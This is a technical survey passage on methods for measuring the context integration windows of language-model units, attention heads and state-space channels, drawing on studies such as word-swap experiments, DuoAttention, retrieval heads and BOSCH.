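Context swapping measures how long an effect lasts after the change, but it changes more than ten words at once, so it doesn't show how much each word contributes. In *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023) changed one word at a time to measure each unit's integration window. This window is how strongly the unit responds to a word as a function of the word's distance.

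The researchers took 600-word sequences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English, and removed the punctuation and capital letters. They replaced a word with one of the five most probable alternatives in that position, according to another language model, then ran the model being tested on both versions. Choosing probable words limits the problem of unfamiliar input, because the altered text is usually about as plausible as the original. Text without punctuation is still unusual for a language model, but both versions lack it.

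Let $a_i[j]$ be a unit's activation at position $j$ of sequence $i$, and $a_i^{k*}[j]$ its activation after a swap at position $k$. The average effect at distance $\Delta$ from the swap, over $I$ sequences and $K$ swaps in each, is

$$\theta[\Delta]=\frac{1}{IK}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|a_i[k+\Delta]-a_i^{k*}[k+\Delta]\big|,\qquad \theta_{\text{norm}}[\Delta]=\frac{\theta[\Delta]}{\theta[0]}.$$

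Suppose swapping the hundredth word changes a unit's activation from 0.80 to 0.30 at that word, and from 0.50 to 0.40 five words later. The differences are 0.5 and 0.1, so the normalised effect at distance 5 is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A single pair of runs gives this value for every unit and every later position.

The method doesn't need attention weights or gradients, so it works on any network whose activations the experimenter can record. Keshishian, Norman-Haignere and Mesgarani had earlier questioned the use of gradients because a gradient gives the effect of an infinitely small change to the input, and it is unclear how that effect relates to the overall computation of a nonlinear network.

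### A fast decline with a long tail

Skrill and Norman-Haignere compared several curves on data they had not used for fitting. The best in every layer was a mixture of a power law and an exponential:

$$\theta_{\text{norm}}[\Delta]\approx c(\Delta+1)^{-a}+(1-c)e^{-b\Delta}.$$

The share $c$ lies between 0 and 1, and larger values of $a$ and $b$ mean a faster decline. One of the rejected curves, a mixture of two exponentials, also has three parameters, so the number of parameters alone doesn't explain the better fit.

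With $c=0.25$, $a=0.5$ and $b=0.7$, which are close to the values in GPT-2's later layers, the effect one word after the swap is

$$0.25\times 2^{-0.5}+0.75\times e^{-0.7}=0.177+0.372\approx 0.55.$$

Twenty words after the swap, it is

$$0.25\times 21^{-0.5}+0.75\times e^{-14}=0.055+0.0000006\approx 0.05.$$

The exponential part accounts for about two thirds of the effect at one word and essentially none at 20 words. At 100 words, the power law still gives an effect of 0.025.

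On this curve, the effect falls below half its starting value by the second word, so a half-maximum rule would give the unit a timescale of 2 words and miss the tail. The tail is small at any one distance but covers many words. Summed over distances from 0 to 599, the power-law part comes to 11.9 and the exponential part to 1.5. The parameter $c$ is the power law's share of the effect at the swapped word, and the power law's share over the whole window can be much larger. Skrill and Norman-Haignere found that in GPT-2's final layer, the total for the power-law part was 20 times the total for the exponential part.

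This total sums absolute differences, so effects in opposite directions add up. They would partly cancel if all 600 words changed at once, so the total doesn't measure the effect of that change.

### Changes across the layers

Skrill and Norman-Haignere first applied the method to the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. The table gives median values across the units in a layer.

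| Parameter | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| $c$, power-law share | 0.108 (layer 1) | 0.274 (layer 11) |
| $a$, power-law rate | 1.022 (layer 3) | 0.512 (layer 12) |
| $b$, exponential rate | 4.386 (layer 2) | 0.697 (layer 6) |

All three changes lengthen the window. With each further word, the exponential part shrinks to about 1% of its value in layer 2, but only to half in layer 6. When $\Delta+1$ grows tenfold, the power-law part falls to about 10% of its value in layer 3 and 31% in layer 12.

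Windows also lengthened with depth in LLaMA and RoBERTa. In LLaMA, which is larger than GPT-2 and was trained on more text, the power-law share increased with depth but the decay rates changed little. RoBERTa, which reads the text on both sides of a word, had symmetrical windows that otherwise changed in much the same way as GPT-2's. All three models are transformers, so these results don't show whether the pattern holds for other architectures.

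In an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the windows were flat at every distance except zero, where the effect was larger. Attention in an untrained transformer spreads almost evenly over all the earlier words. Skrill and Norman-Haignere attribute the peak at zero to the residual connections, which pass each position's own vector directly from layer to layer. Training therefore produced the decline with distance.

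In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) later used word swaps on versions of GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters. Their training method arranges units on a two-dimensional sheet and encourages neighbours to have similar weights. They found clusters of units with mainly exponential windows, clusters with mainly power-law windows, and another cluster that neither curve described well. Some clustering is expected because units with similar weights tend to respond to similar distances. A higher $a$ means a faster decline, not a slower one as the paper states. At a distance of 20 words, the power-law term without its factor $c$ is 0.22 for $a=0.5$ and 0.05 for $a=1$.

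### Windows that change at sentence boundaries

Skrill and Norman-Haignere call a window "position-yoked" if it depends only on distance and "structure-yoked" if it changes at phrase or sentence boundaries. To tell the two apart, they joined five random 12-word sentences without punctuation and compared swaps on either side of each boundary.

Let $\Theta[j,k]$ be the average change in a unit's activation at position $j$ after a swap at position $k$. The first boundary lies between words 12 and 13. Swapping word 13 and recording the activation at word 16 tests a distance of three words within one sentence. Swapping word 12 and recording at word 15 tests the same distance across the boundary. The measure adds up such differences over 11 distances:

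$$\delta=\sum_{\Delta}\big(\Theta[13+\Delta,13]-\Theta[12+\Delta,12]\big).$$

If only distance matters, $\delta$ is close to zero. If the boundary weakens the effect of earlier words, $\delta$ is positive.

Skrill and Norman-Haignere used only single-token words and made the swaps about equally large at every position, so that differences in token count or swap size could not produce a boundary effect. In GPT-2, the median $\delta$ at the boundaries rose from 0.003 in layer 1 to 0.074 in layer 12. It stayed near zero elsewhere in the text and in every layer of the untrained model. The boundary effect also grew with depth in LLaMA and RoBERTa.

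The effect was similar for sentences of 8 and 36 words, and it also appeared at the boundaries of six-word noun phrases. It was somewhat smaller in ordinary prose than between random sentences, probably because consecutive sentences in prose are related, so words from the previous sentence remain relevant. Paragraph boundaries had no more effect than sentence boundaries, but the paragraphs came from ChatGPT and did not always change topic, so this test could easily have missed a difference.

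The boundary effect in GPT-2 is a partial drop, whereas most of the LSTM's units reset almost completely at a full stop. The comparison is uneven because the LSTM's input included the full stop, while in GPT-2's input only the words indicated the boundary. Running word swaps on both models, with and without punctuation, would show how much of the difference comes from the architecture.

### What each method can miss

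Swapping a single word can miss information that several words share. Suppose a passage mentions a ship, a harbour and a mast, and a unit's activation depends on whether the text is about sailing. Changing "harbour" to "station" may not affect the unit, because "ship" and "mast" still indicate the topic. Replacing the whole passage would reveal the dependence. Context swapping is therefore better for detecting memory of the general topic, and word swapping for measuring how the influence of individual words declines with distance.

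Both methods average over many texts and can miss a unit that responds to distant text only in rare circumstances. A unit that records whether a quotation is still open might keep that information for hundreds of words, but a swap that leaves the quotation mark in place won't affect it. Skrill and Norman-Haignere removed all punctuation, so their test could not detect such a unit. To look for one, an experimenter would have to swap the specific item it might be tracking.

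Context-swapping results would also need to be interpreted differently for a transformer. Its attention can still reach the altered words, so a unit's activations may never fully converge, or may diverge again when attention at a later word returns to the context. A single logistic curve can't describe such a rebound, so the experimenter should plot the differences before fitting anything. Chien and colleagues excluded units whose differences grew during the shared segment. This is reasonable when measuring decay, but in a transformer it would remove some of the most interesting units.

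A related method measures how much input determines a unit's response, instead of how long an old input affects it. In *Understanding Adaptive, Multiscale Temporal Integration in Deep Speech Recognition Systems*, Keshishian, Norman-Haignere and Mesgarani (2021) cut recorded speech into segments of 20 milliseconds to 2.48 seconds. They played all the segments of a given length to a network in two random orders, so each segment had different neighbours in each order. If a segment is longer than a unit's integration window, at some moment the unit's response depends only on that segment and is the same in both orders. They defined the window as the shortest segment length at which the correlation between the two sets of responses reached 0.75.

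This can differ from the delay that context swapping measures. For example, a unit that responded only to the words 10 to 12 positions back would take 12 shared words to converge after a context swap, but a three-word segment would be enough to determine its response.

Keshishian and colleagues tested DeepSpeech2, a speech recogniser with convolutional and LSTM layers. The median window grew from 58 milliseconds in the first layer to 592 milliseconds in the last LSTM layer. In an untrained copy, the LSTM layers all had medians between 167 and 204 milliseconds, so training had shortened the early windows and lengthened the later ones. Stretching the speech lengthened the windows in later layers almost in proportion, so these windows cover a certain number of sounds or words rather than a fixed length of time.

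By contrast, Norman-Haignere, Keshishian and colleagues (2024), in *Time-yoked integration throughout human auditory cortex*, found that integration windows differed by only about 5% between stretched and compressed speech, although the durations of the speech sounds differed by a factor of three. They recorded responses from the auditory cortex of 16 epilepsy patients. A network can thus have short windows in early stages and long ones in later stages, as the cortex does, even if its later stages work differently.

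*Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* (2026) applies another half-maximum rule to whole layers. It scrambles the input at different scales and finds the scale at which a layer's correlation across conditions falls to half its maximum. The layers' windows grew roughly exponentially with depth in its network, which was inspired by biological memory.

### Sensitivity and use

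All these methods measure a unit's sensitivity to earlier input, not whether the network uses that input to make better predictions. Units in the untrained GPT-2 responded about equally to words at every distance, even though the network had random weights and had not learned to predict anything from those words. A long window is therefore not evidence of useful memory by itself, and training GPT-2 made its windows shorter.

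A change in a trained network's activations can leave its predictions unchanged. For example, a unit might raise the score of every word in the vocabulary by the same amount. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so they would stay the same. Changes in two units can also cancel each other out later in the network.

Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025), in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, tested HuBERT, a transformer trained on unlabelled speech. They shortened the audio around a chosen moment and compared the activations at that moment with those from the full recording. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the speech sound from the activations. The classifier's error rate was close to its full-context value once the window reached 2 seconds, but the activations kept changing until about 4 seconds. The audio between those two limits might still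 matter for a different task.

Meng and colleagues also found that a longer effective context did not guarantee better results. Six-layer transformers they trained to recognise speech sounds or words were sensitive to more context than HuBERT and similar 12-layer models, but had slightly higher error rates.

Even when a distant word affects the predictions, the change in activation is a poor measure of its effect on the loss. If a model's probabilities are accurate, a small change to them raises the expected loss roughly in proportion to the square of the change. A word with a tenth of the effect on the activations would then have about a hundredth of the effect on the loss. An effect on activations that falls as $1/\sqrt{\Delta}$, as the power-law part does when $a=0.5$, would correspond to an effect on the loss that falls as $1/\Delta$. Comparing a unit's decay exponent directly with one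 from a loss curve can therefore make distant text seem more useful to the model than it is.

An experimenter can test whether a network uses the information a unit retains by combining context swapping with ablation and recording the loss. The losses below are invented.

| | True context | Random context | Cost of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 3.00 | 3.10 | 0.10 |
| Unit disabled | 3.04 | 3.12 | 0.08 |

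Disabling the unit raises the loss by 0.04 nats with the true context and by 0.02 nats with a random context, which gives the unit no relevant information to contribute. Only the remaining 0.02 nats depend on the true context. That is one fifth of the 0.10 nats by which the loss rises when a random context replaces the true one and the unit is intact. If this swap also raised the loss by 0.10 nats with the unit disabled, the unit would contribute nothing to the network's use of the context, however long its window, unless other units had taken over its role. Disabling groups of units with similar windows, as Chien and colleagues did, makes such a backup less likely to hide the effect.

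## Testing how far back an attention head matters

An attention head is easier to test than most units because its attention weights show which positions it draws on, and an experimenter can block some of those positions. Attention weight on distant tokens is the weakest evidence that a head has a long reach. A change in the head's output when it is limited to nearby tokens is better evidence, because it shows that distant tokens affect the output. The strongest evidence is a rise in the model's loss when the experimenter restricts or removes the head, because it shows that the model's predictions depend on the head.

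### Where the weight falls

Let $a_{tj}$ be the weight that a head at position $t$ gives to position $j$. Choose a local window $\mathcal{I}_t$ made up of the most recent tokens and the first few tokens of the text, which often act as attention sinks. The attention mass within the window is

$$m_t=\sum_{j\in\mathcal{I}_t}a_{tj},$$

and the mean attended distance over $N$ positions is

$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{j}a_{tj}\,|t-j|.$$

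A head that gives 0.9 of its weight to the previous token and 0.1 to a token 1,000 positions back has a mean attended distance of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9, although it gives no weight to any token near that distance. Reporting the total weight within each of several window lengths avoids this problem. Weight on attention sinks also inflates the mean distance, so the experimenter should exclude it and rescale the remaining weights.

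Heads differ consistently on these measures. Jeon and Ham (2026), in *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models*, calculated the mean attended distance of every head in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked text over several steps. They ranked the heads for each of 700 samples, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.94. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) found that each head's average distance in Qwen2.5-7B followed a stable pattern as the context grew from 4,000 to 100,000 tokens.

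The most detailed record of where attention falls is a census of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, ran the model on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels and sorted the attention from 102,400 positions by where it landed. Sinks took 60% of the total. The rest divided as follows:

| Where the attention fell | Share, excluding sinks |
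|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Commas, articles and other function tokens 65 or more back | 17.3% |
| Earlier occurrences of the current token, and their neighbours | 5.9% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting, matching quotes and brackets | 5.8% |

Distant content words therefore received only about 7% of all attention when sinks are included. They were still the largest category for 490 heads, more heads than for any other category. But this category covers almost 2,000 positions, while most of the others cover a handful, so even a head that spread its attention evenly over the passage would fall into it. For the median head, the largest category held just 23% of the non-sink attention, so few heads specialise in one kind of position.

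Oskin also tested whether the attention helped predict the next word. One rule found the earlier occurrence of the current token that a group of heads attended to, and predicted the token that followed it. For example, after "said the", the heads might attend to the "the" in "said my convict to the sergeant" hundreds of tokens earlier, and the rule would predict "sergeant". With the best 16 heads, adding this rule to a simple word-count predictor raised its agreement with Mistral's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points. Always copying from the latest occurrence added only 0.6 to 0.7 points. Thirteen of the 16 heads were the same whichever half of the novels Oskin used to choose them, and all 13 were in layers 15 to 22.

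The 16 heads with the most attention on distant function tokens added at most 0.14 points, so a large share of distant attention seems to carry almost no information about the next word. However, the rules covered only copying, and Oskin did not disable any heads, so the census shows where attention goes and how well it predicts the next word, but not which heads the model needs. The census also counts attention as "far" starting at 65 tokens, a much shorter distance than most claims about long context involve.

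### Small weights on large vectors

A head's output depends on its value vectors as well as its attention weights. Suppose a head gives 95% of its weight to nearby tokens, whose combined value vector has a length of 1, and 5% to a distant token whose value vector has a length of 20. The nearby tokens contribute a vector of length 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, and the distant token contributes one of length 0.05 × 20 = 1. A measure based only on weights would classify the head as almost entirely local, although the distant token contributes more than half of the sum of the two lengths.

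Comparing the output with what the head would produce from the window alone catches this. That restricted output is the usual weighted average, with the weights in the window rescaled to sum to one:

$$o_{\mathcal{I}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{I}}a_jv_j.$$

If $o_{\text{far}}$ is the same average over the tokens outside the window, the full output is $o=m\,o_{\mathcal{I}}+(1-m)\,o_{\text{far}}$, so the restriction changes it by

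$$o-o_{\mathcal{I}}=(1-m)\,(o_{\text{far}}-o_{\mathcal{I}}).$$

Attention mass gives only the first factor. In the example, $1-m$ is 0.05, but the second factor has a length of about 20, so the output changes by about 1. Attention mass can also overstate how much distant tokens matter. A head may put half its weight on them, yet its output may barely change when it loses them, because the nearby tokens have almost the same average.

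A twentyfold difference in length is extreme but plausible. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the lengths of value vectors in BERT, an earlier model of the same kind as RoBERTa, after each head's output matrix had transformed them. The standard deviation of the lengths was typically 22% of the average, but in the most variable head the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) also found that tokens that receive little attention can have very long value vectors.

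Rarer words had longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but a word's rarity was almost unrelated to the attention it received. If large language models behave the same way, attention weights overstate the contribution of common distant tokens, such as commas, and understate that of rare ones, such as names.

### Limiting a head to a local window

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, were among the first to classify heads by what happens when they lose access to distant tokens. They gave each head a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that mixes its full output with its restricted output:

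$$\alpha\,o+(1-\alpha)\,o_{\mathcal{I}}.$$

All gates started at 1. The researchers froze the model and trained only the gates for 2,000 steps. They trained them to keep the final activations close to the original ones, while a penalty pushed every gate towards 0. A gate stays high only if restricting its head would noticeably change the final activations.

They measured that change only on ten 32-word passkeys, which they hid in long texts and asked the model to recall. Training the gates on ordinary text worked less well, because most of its tokens are predictable from nearby words. Choosing heads by their attention weights also worked less well than training the gates.

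On most long-context tasks, a version of Llama-2-7B did about as well with full attention in only 25% of its heads as with full attention in all of them. A version of Llama-3-8B needed 50%. In Llama 3, several heads share one set of keys and values, so the method has to restrict either all the heads in a group or none of them. If one head needs distant text, every head in its group keeps full attention, which may partly explain the higher figure.

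DuoAttention gives each head a permanent label. In *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025) tested whether heads change behaviour from one token to the next. They used a window containing the first 16 tokens and the latest 112. At each step, they labelled a head local if its attention mass in the window exceeded a threshold, such as 60%. They then replaced that head's output with one computed from the window alone. For comparison, they permanently restricted the heads that most often qualified as local to the window.

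Permanent labels could cover up to 60% of heads without harming the results, and labels that changed with each token could cover up to 90%. In Llama 3 8B, the gain was about 20 percentage points on RULER and 5 to 10 on LongBench. Some heads were local more than 95% of the time, some less than half the time, and others switched. A head's mean attended distance does not show this switching, even if that mean is nearly the same in every text.

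Donhauser and colleagues also kept a long context but replaced the question about it with "Can you describe LLMs in a few sentences?" The model then used far fewer heads for distant text, and nearly all heads outside the first layer were local. An experimenter who measured heads only on such questions would conclude that the model has hardly any long-range heads.

The labels rely on attention mass, so they can miss the effect of small weights on large value vectors. But test scores held up at a threshold of 60%, which allows a head to lose up to 40% of its attention, so much of the discarded attention must have been unimportant for these tasks. Some of it was harmful, since Qwen2-7B gained more than 15 points on RULER at 16,000 tokens with 85% of its heads restricted on average, although it had started from a very low score.

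Labelling heads in this way requires the full attention scores, which defeats the purpose if the aim is to save computation. Donhauser and colleagues therefore estimated the distant part. If the scores $s_j$ of $T_{\text{far}}$ distant tokens follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\sum_{j\notin\mathcal{I}}e^{s_j}\approx T_{\text{far}}\,e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}.$$

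Both $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ could be calculated from the current query and the average statistics of the keys. Oddly, statistics from a prompt of random words gave more reliable results than statistics from the prompt itself. The estimate usually matched or beat the best permanent labels, so the choice between near and far attention depends largely on the query and the nearby keys.

### Retrieval heads and what followed

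Researchers were already disabling attention heads to measure their importance by 2019. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, applied the method to heads that copy information from a long text, which they called "retrieval heads". They hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model to repeat it. A head scored a hit on a token if its largest attention weight fell on that token in the hidden sentence just as the model was writing it. The head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence's tokens on which it scored a hit:

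$$\text{retrieval score}=\frac{\text{tokens the head attended to most as the model copied them}}{\text{tokens in the hidden sentence}}.$$

Each head's score is an average over about 600 tests per model. Only 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and 45 to 73% scored zero. Disabling the top 50 heads brought every model's score on the retrieval test below 50 out of 100, while disabling 50 random heads did much less damage. Disabling the top heads also reduced accuracy on questions about recent news articles by up to 23%, but made little difference when the model answered general questions directly from what it had learned in training.

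The retrieval score counts only literal copying. Later methods identify heads that attend to relevant passages in more realistic tasks, such as the query-focused retrieval heads that *DySCO* (2026) uses. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025), Zhu, Li and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They ranked its 672 heads by their attention to that document. They then changed a head's total weight on the document from $\pi$ to $\pi^{\tau}$ and rescaled its other weights to keep the total at 1. With $\tau=0.1$, a weight of 0.2 becomes 0.85.

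Increasing attention to the relevant document in the top 20 heads raised the share of correct answers from 59% to 91.6%, higher than the 84.7% the model achieved with that document alone. Reducing attention to it in those heads lowered the share to as little as 32%, close to the 27.6% the model achieved without the document. Increasing attention in fewer than 20 random heads had almost no effect. Changing the attention weights in both directions provides stronger evidence than disabling the heads, because accuracy rose and fell with the attention to one document while the heads stayed active.

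Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that the set of active retrieval heads changes from token to token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of about 13 heads met the copying criterion at each step, but 238 of the 1,024 met it at least once. The sets of active heads at consecutive steps overlapped by only 28%, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either.

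The experimenters also ran each step twice, first to identify the active heads and then with those heads disabled. Disabling the active heads damaged retrieval far more than disabling a similar number of heads from a fixed top-ranked list. The comparison favours the active heads because the experimenters chose them for attending to the right token at that step, while many heads on the fixed list were attending elsewhere. The result shows that a fixed list leaves out many of the heads that retrieve information, but not that the heads on the list are unimportant.

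### Removing the most global and most local heads

To test whether attention distance predicts a head's importance, Jeon and Ham removed heads from their diffusion model. In each layer, they called the quarter of heads with the largest mean attended distance "global" and the quarter with the smallest "local", then set one group's outputs to zero. The test documents had masked words in the middle and the evidence for them on both sides, at distances that varied between samples.

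Removing the global heads reduced accuracy much more than removing the local heads, and the gap widened as the evidence moved farther away. The widening is the most informative part of the result, because setting a head's output to zero also removes its processing of nearby text. A larger overall loss could therefore mean only that the global heads are more useful in general, but that would not easily explain a gap that grows with distance.

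When Jeon and Ham removed the global heads from one layer at a time, the effect also varied greatly between layers, so a long mean distance doesn't guarantee that a head matters. They then amplified the part of the global heads' output that the local heads in the same layer didn't share. This improved accuracy, especially when the evidence was far away.

*Autonomy-of-Heads* reached a similar result by restricting heads instead of removing them. It sorted heads by the effective rank of their query and key matrices, which is roughly the number of independent directions a matrix uses. Heads with a low effective rank tended to attend farther back. Limiting them to the first and most recent tokens quickly destroyed passkey retrieval, while limiting heads with a high effective rank had little effect.

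### Choosing heads together

Ranking heads one at a time assumes that restricting one head doesn't change how much the others matter. This fails if two heads can retrieve the same name, because the model may still work when either head is restricted but not when both are. In *BOSCH*, Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026) avoided this assumption by searching for a whole set of heads that can work with short windows. They tested Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 30 billion parameters and limited the chosen heads to the most recent 1,024 tokens.

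Trying every combination of hundreds of heads is impossible, so BOSCH divides the search into three steps. It first works from the top layer down, looking in each layer for heads it can restrict to short windows with little damage, while keeping the restrictions already made in higher layers. It then assigns more short windows to the layers that tolerated them best. Finally, it searches jointly over the heads of all layers with the same quota. It measures damage by accuracy on tests of finding a fact hidden in a long text.

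Ghaddar and colleagues compared BOSCH with six methods that rank heads individually. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the table shows the results of BOSCH and the best of the six methods in each case.

| Share of heads restricted | Hidden facts: BOSCH | Hidden facts: best ranking | LongBench: BOSCH | LongBench: best ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 99.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| 25% | 98.9 | 98.0 | 52.2 | 51.1 |
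| 50% | 90.3 | 89.3 | 41.8 | 34.7 |
| 75% | 72.7 | 64.9 | 31.6 | 29.3 |
| 87.5% | 42.5 | 33.9 | 28.6 | 27.3 |

BOSCH scored higher at every share of restricted heads, in this model and the other three. Its advantage at finding hidden facts grew once more than half the heads had short windows. BOSCH chose the heads using similar tests, which may have helped it there, but its search did not use LongBench.

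The ranking method that did best on hidden facts with 25% of heads restricted scored only 13.0 with 75% restricted, while the method that did worst at 25% did best at 75%. A ranking that seems to identify local heads correctly can therefore fail when the experimenter restricts more heads.

Of the heads BOSCH restricted at 25%, 26 to 30% were no longer restricted at 50%. If each head had a fixed importance, all of them would have stayed restricted. Ghaddar and colleagues attribute the change to interactions between heads. Some of it could also be chance, because a limited search may find different sets that work equally well. Repeating the search at the same share and comparing the resulting sets would show how much is due to chance.

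They also continued training the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models with 75% of heads restricted. After 2.5 billion tokens, the models had almost recovered their original scores on finding hidden facts, but not on LongBench. The immediate drop therefore shows how much the existing model relied on those heads' distant attention, rather than how much any model of that design would need it.

### Distant information through local heads

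A head that attends only to nearby positions can still supply distant information, because earlier layers may have copied it to those positions. Suppose every head can attend to the previous 256 tokens, and the name "Ruiz" is 1,000 tokens before the target. A head in layer 1 can copy the name to a position 250 tokens later, heads in layers 2 and 3 can each move it 250 tokens farther, and a head in layer 4 can then fetch it from 250 tokens back. Replacing "Ruiz" with "Okafor" in the input changes the layer 4 head's output, although limiting that head to 256 tokens has no effect. Over 22 layers, as in the all-local version of the Routing Transformer, such a relay could cover more than 5,000 tokens.

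Rae and Razavi (2020), in *Do Transformers Need Deep Long-Range Memory?*, had found that only a few layers need direct access to distant text. They trained versions of Transformer-XL in which some layers could attend to thousands of earlier positions and the others had a memory of only 128. On WikiText-103, the 18-layer model had a perplexity of 18.3 with long memory in every layer. With long memory in only three layers, the result depended on which three:

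| Layers with long memory | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 18.3 | |
| 3, evenly spaced | 18.4 | 0.005 |
| Last 3 | 18.6 | 0.016 |
| First 3 | 20.1 | 0.094 |

On a second dataset, which the models read one character at a time, a model with long memory only in the final layer performed better than one with long memory in the first 12 of its 24 layers. Rae and Razavi suggest that the lower layers have to assemble characters into units such as names before a later layer can usefully search for an earlier mention of a name. Because they trained each version separately, these results show which layers need long memory for the model to perform well, but they don't show which layers an ordinary Transformer-XL relies on.

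Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, observed relaying more directly in V-JEPA, a video transformer with 384 heads that divides each video into small patches. They kept either the half of the heads with the shortest spatial attention distances or the half with the longest, slightly changed the central patch, and measured the response at the edge of the image. The response was stronger with the long-distance heads in early layers, but stronger with the short-distance heads in later layers, so a chain of short steps carried the change farther than the attention distances alone would suggest.

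They also estimated each head's importance by disabling a random quarter of the heads 3,000 times. With $D(S_n)$ as the drop in accuracy when the set $S_n$ was disabled, the importance of head $h$ was the average drop over the $N_h$ trials that included it:

$$I(h)=\frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{n:\,h\in S_n}D(S_n).$$

Disabling the most important quarter of heads by this measure reduced action-recognition accuracy by 34.3 percentage points. Disabling the quarter with the shortest spatial distances reduced it by 43.6 points, although many of these heads ranked low in importance. This fits a relay, which can survive losing a few links but not most. But the short-distance heads also do a lot of local processing, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show how much of the damage came from losing distant information.

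### Running both tests on one head

Altering the distant text tests whether its information reaches a head by any route. Restricting the head tests whether the head fetches that information directly. An experimenter can do both with the same set of texts:

1. Choose a distance, such as 1,000 tokens, and make a second version of each text in which everything farther back is different. Keep the length and the first few tokens the same.
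2. Run the model on both versions and record how much the head's output at the target position changes.
3. Return to the original text and recalculate the head's output using only the first few tokens and the last 1,000. This needs no further pass through the model, because the queries, keys and values stay the same.
4. Calculate the restricted output for the altered text as well. The window contains no altered tokens, so any difference between the two restricted outputs must come from information that earlier layers relayed.

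The results below are invented. They give the change in output as a share of the original output's length.

| Head | Distant text altered | Head restricted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.38 | It reads distant content directly |
| B | 0.40 | 0.01 | It receives distant content through earlier layers |
| C | 0.02 | 0.25 | It attends to distant tokens that are similar in any text, such as commas |
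| D | 0.01 | 0.01 | It uses only nearby text |

Heads A and B respond equally to the altered text, so we can't distinguish them with the first test alone. From restriction alone, we might conclude that A and C are both long-range heads, although the content of the distant text hardly affects C.

The experimenter then compares the loss on both versions of the text, with and without the restriction, to find out whether the model needs the head's direct access, as in the earlier test of a single unit. If altering the distant text raises the loss less once the head is restricted, the difference depends on the head's direct access to that text. Restricting the head is better here than zeroing its output, because the head can still use nearby text. The window should include the sinks, because Oskin found in two layers of Mistral-7B that moving a head's sink attention onto its last 64 tokens did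 more harm than removing the head.

The result can also depend on where the head is restricted. Restricting it only at the target position tests whether it retrieves distant information for that prediction. Restricting it at every position also prevents it from bringing distant information to intermediate positions, where later layers could use it. A head that shows no effect when restricted only at the target might therefore show a large one when restricted everywhere.

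A change in one head's output can affect the loss through several routes, because it also changes the input to later heads. *HydraHead* (2026) separates these routes by holding the output of all later attention layers at its original value. The altered head can then affect the prediction only directly or through the layers that process each position separately. If the loss barely changes under this condition but rises when the later heads' outputs can change, the head matters mainly because it supplies information to them.

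## Testing memory length in state-space model channels

An experimenter can limit an attention head to nearby positions because the head reads each position separately. A state-space channel, like an LSTM unit, carries information about earlier inputs only in its current state, so research on these channels usually starts with how quickly that information fades.

### How a channel forgets

At each token, a Mamba channel updates its state $h$ from its input $x_t$:

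$$h_t=\bar A_t\,h_{t-1}+\bar B_t\,x_t,\qquad \bar A_t=e^{A\Delta_t},\qquad \bar B_t=\Delta_t B_t.$$

$A$ is a negative number that stays fixed after training. The model computes $B_t$ and the step size $\Delta_t$, which is always positive, from the current token. The factor $\bar A_t$ therefore lies between 0 and 1. A step size near zero preserves almost all of the old state and adds almost nothing from the token, while a large one erases most of the old state and adds more of the new input.

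The share of the old state that survives $L$ more tokens is the product of their factors. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so

$$\prod_{k=1}^{L}\bar A_k=\exp\Big(A\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Delta_k\Big).$$

A channel with $A=-0.01$ and an average step size of 0.1 keeps $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, of its state over 2,000 tokens, because the step sizes add up to 200. Over 16,000 tokens they add up to 1,600, and the channel keeps about one ten-millionth of its state. With the same step sizes and $A=-1$, a channel loses half its state in $\ln 2/0.1$, or about 7, tokens.

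These half-lives are averages, and the actual values can vary greatly with the text. If 99 tokens have a step size of 0.001 and the hundredth has a step size of 9.9, the average is still about 0.1. With $A=-1$, the channel then keeps 91% of its state through the first 99 tokens and loses nearly all of it at the hundredth.

### The time constant of an LSTM unit

An LSTM's forget gate plays the same role as $\bar A_t$. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, considered a unit that receives no further input and whose forget gate stays at $f$. After $t$ tokens, its memory has shrunk to

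$$f^{\,t}=e^{-t/T},\qquad T=-\frac{1}{\ln f}.$$

The time constant $T$ is the number of tokens after which 37% remains. A gate of 0.9 gives 9.5 tokens, and a gate of 0.99 gives 99.5. On real text the gate varies, so Mahto and colleagues put its average into the formula. This can overstate the memory. If the gate is 0.99 for nine tokens and 0.1 for the tenth, its average of 0.90 gives a time constant of 9.6 tokens, but the product of the ten gates gives 4.2. Averaging the gates' logarithms avoids the error.

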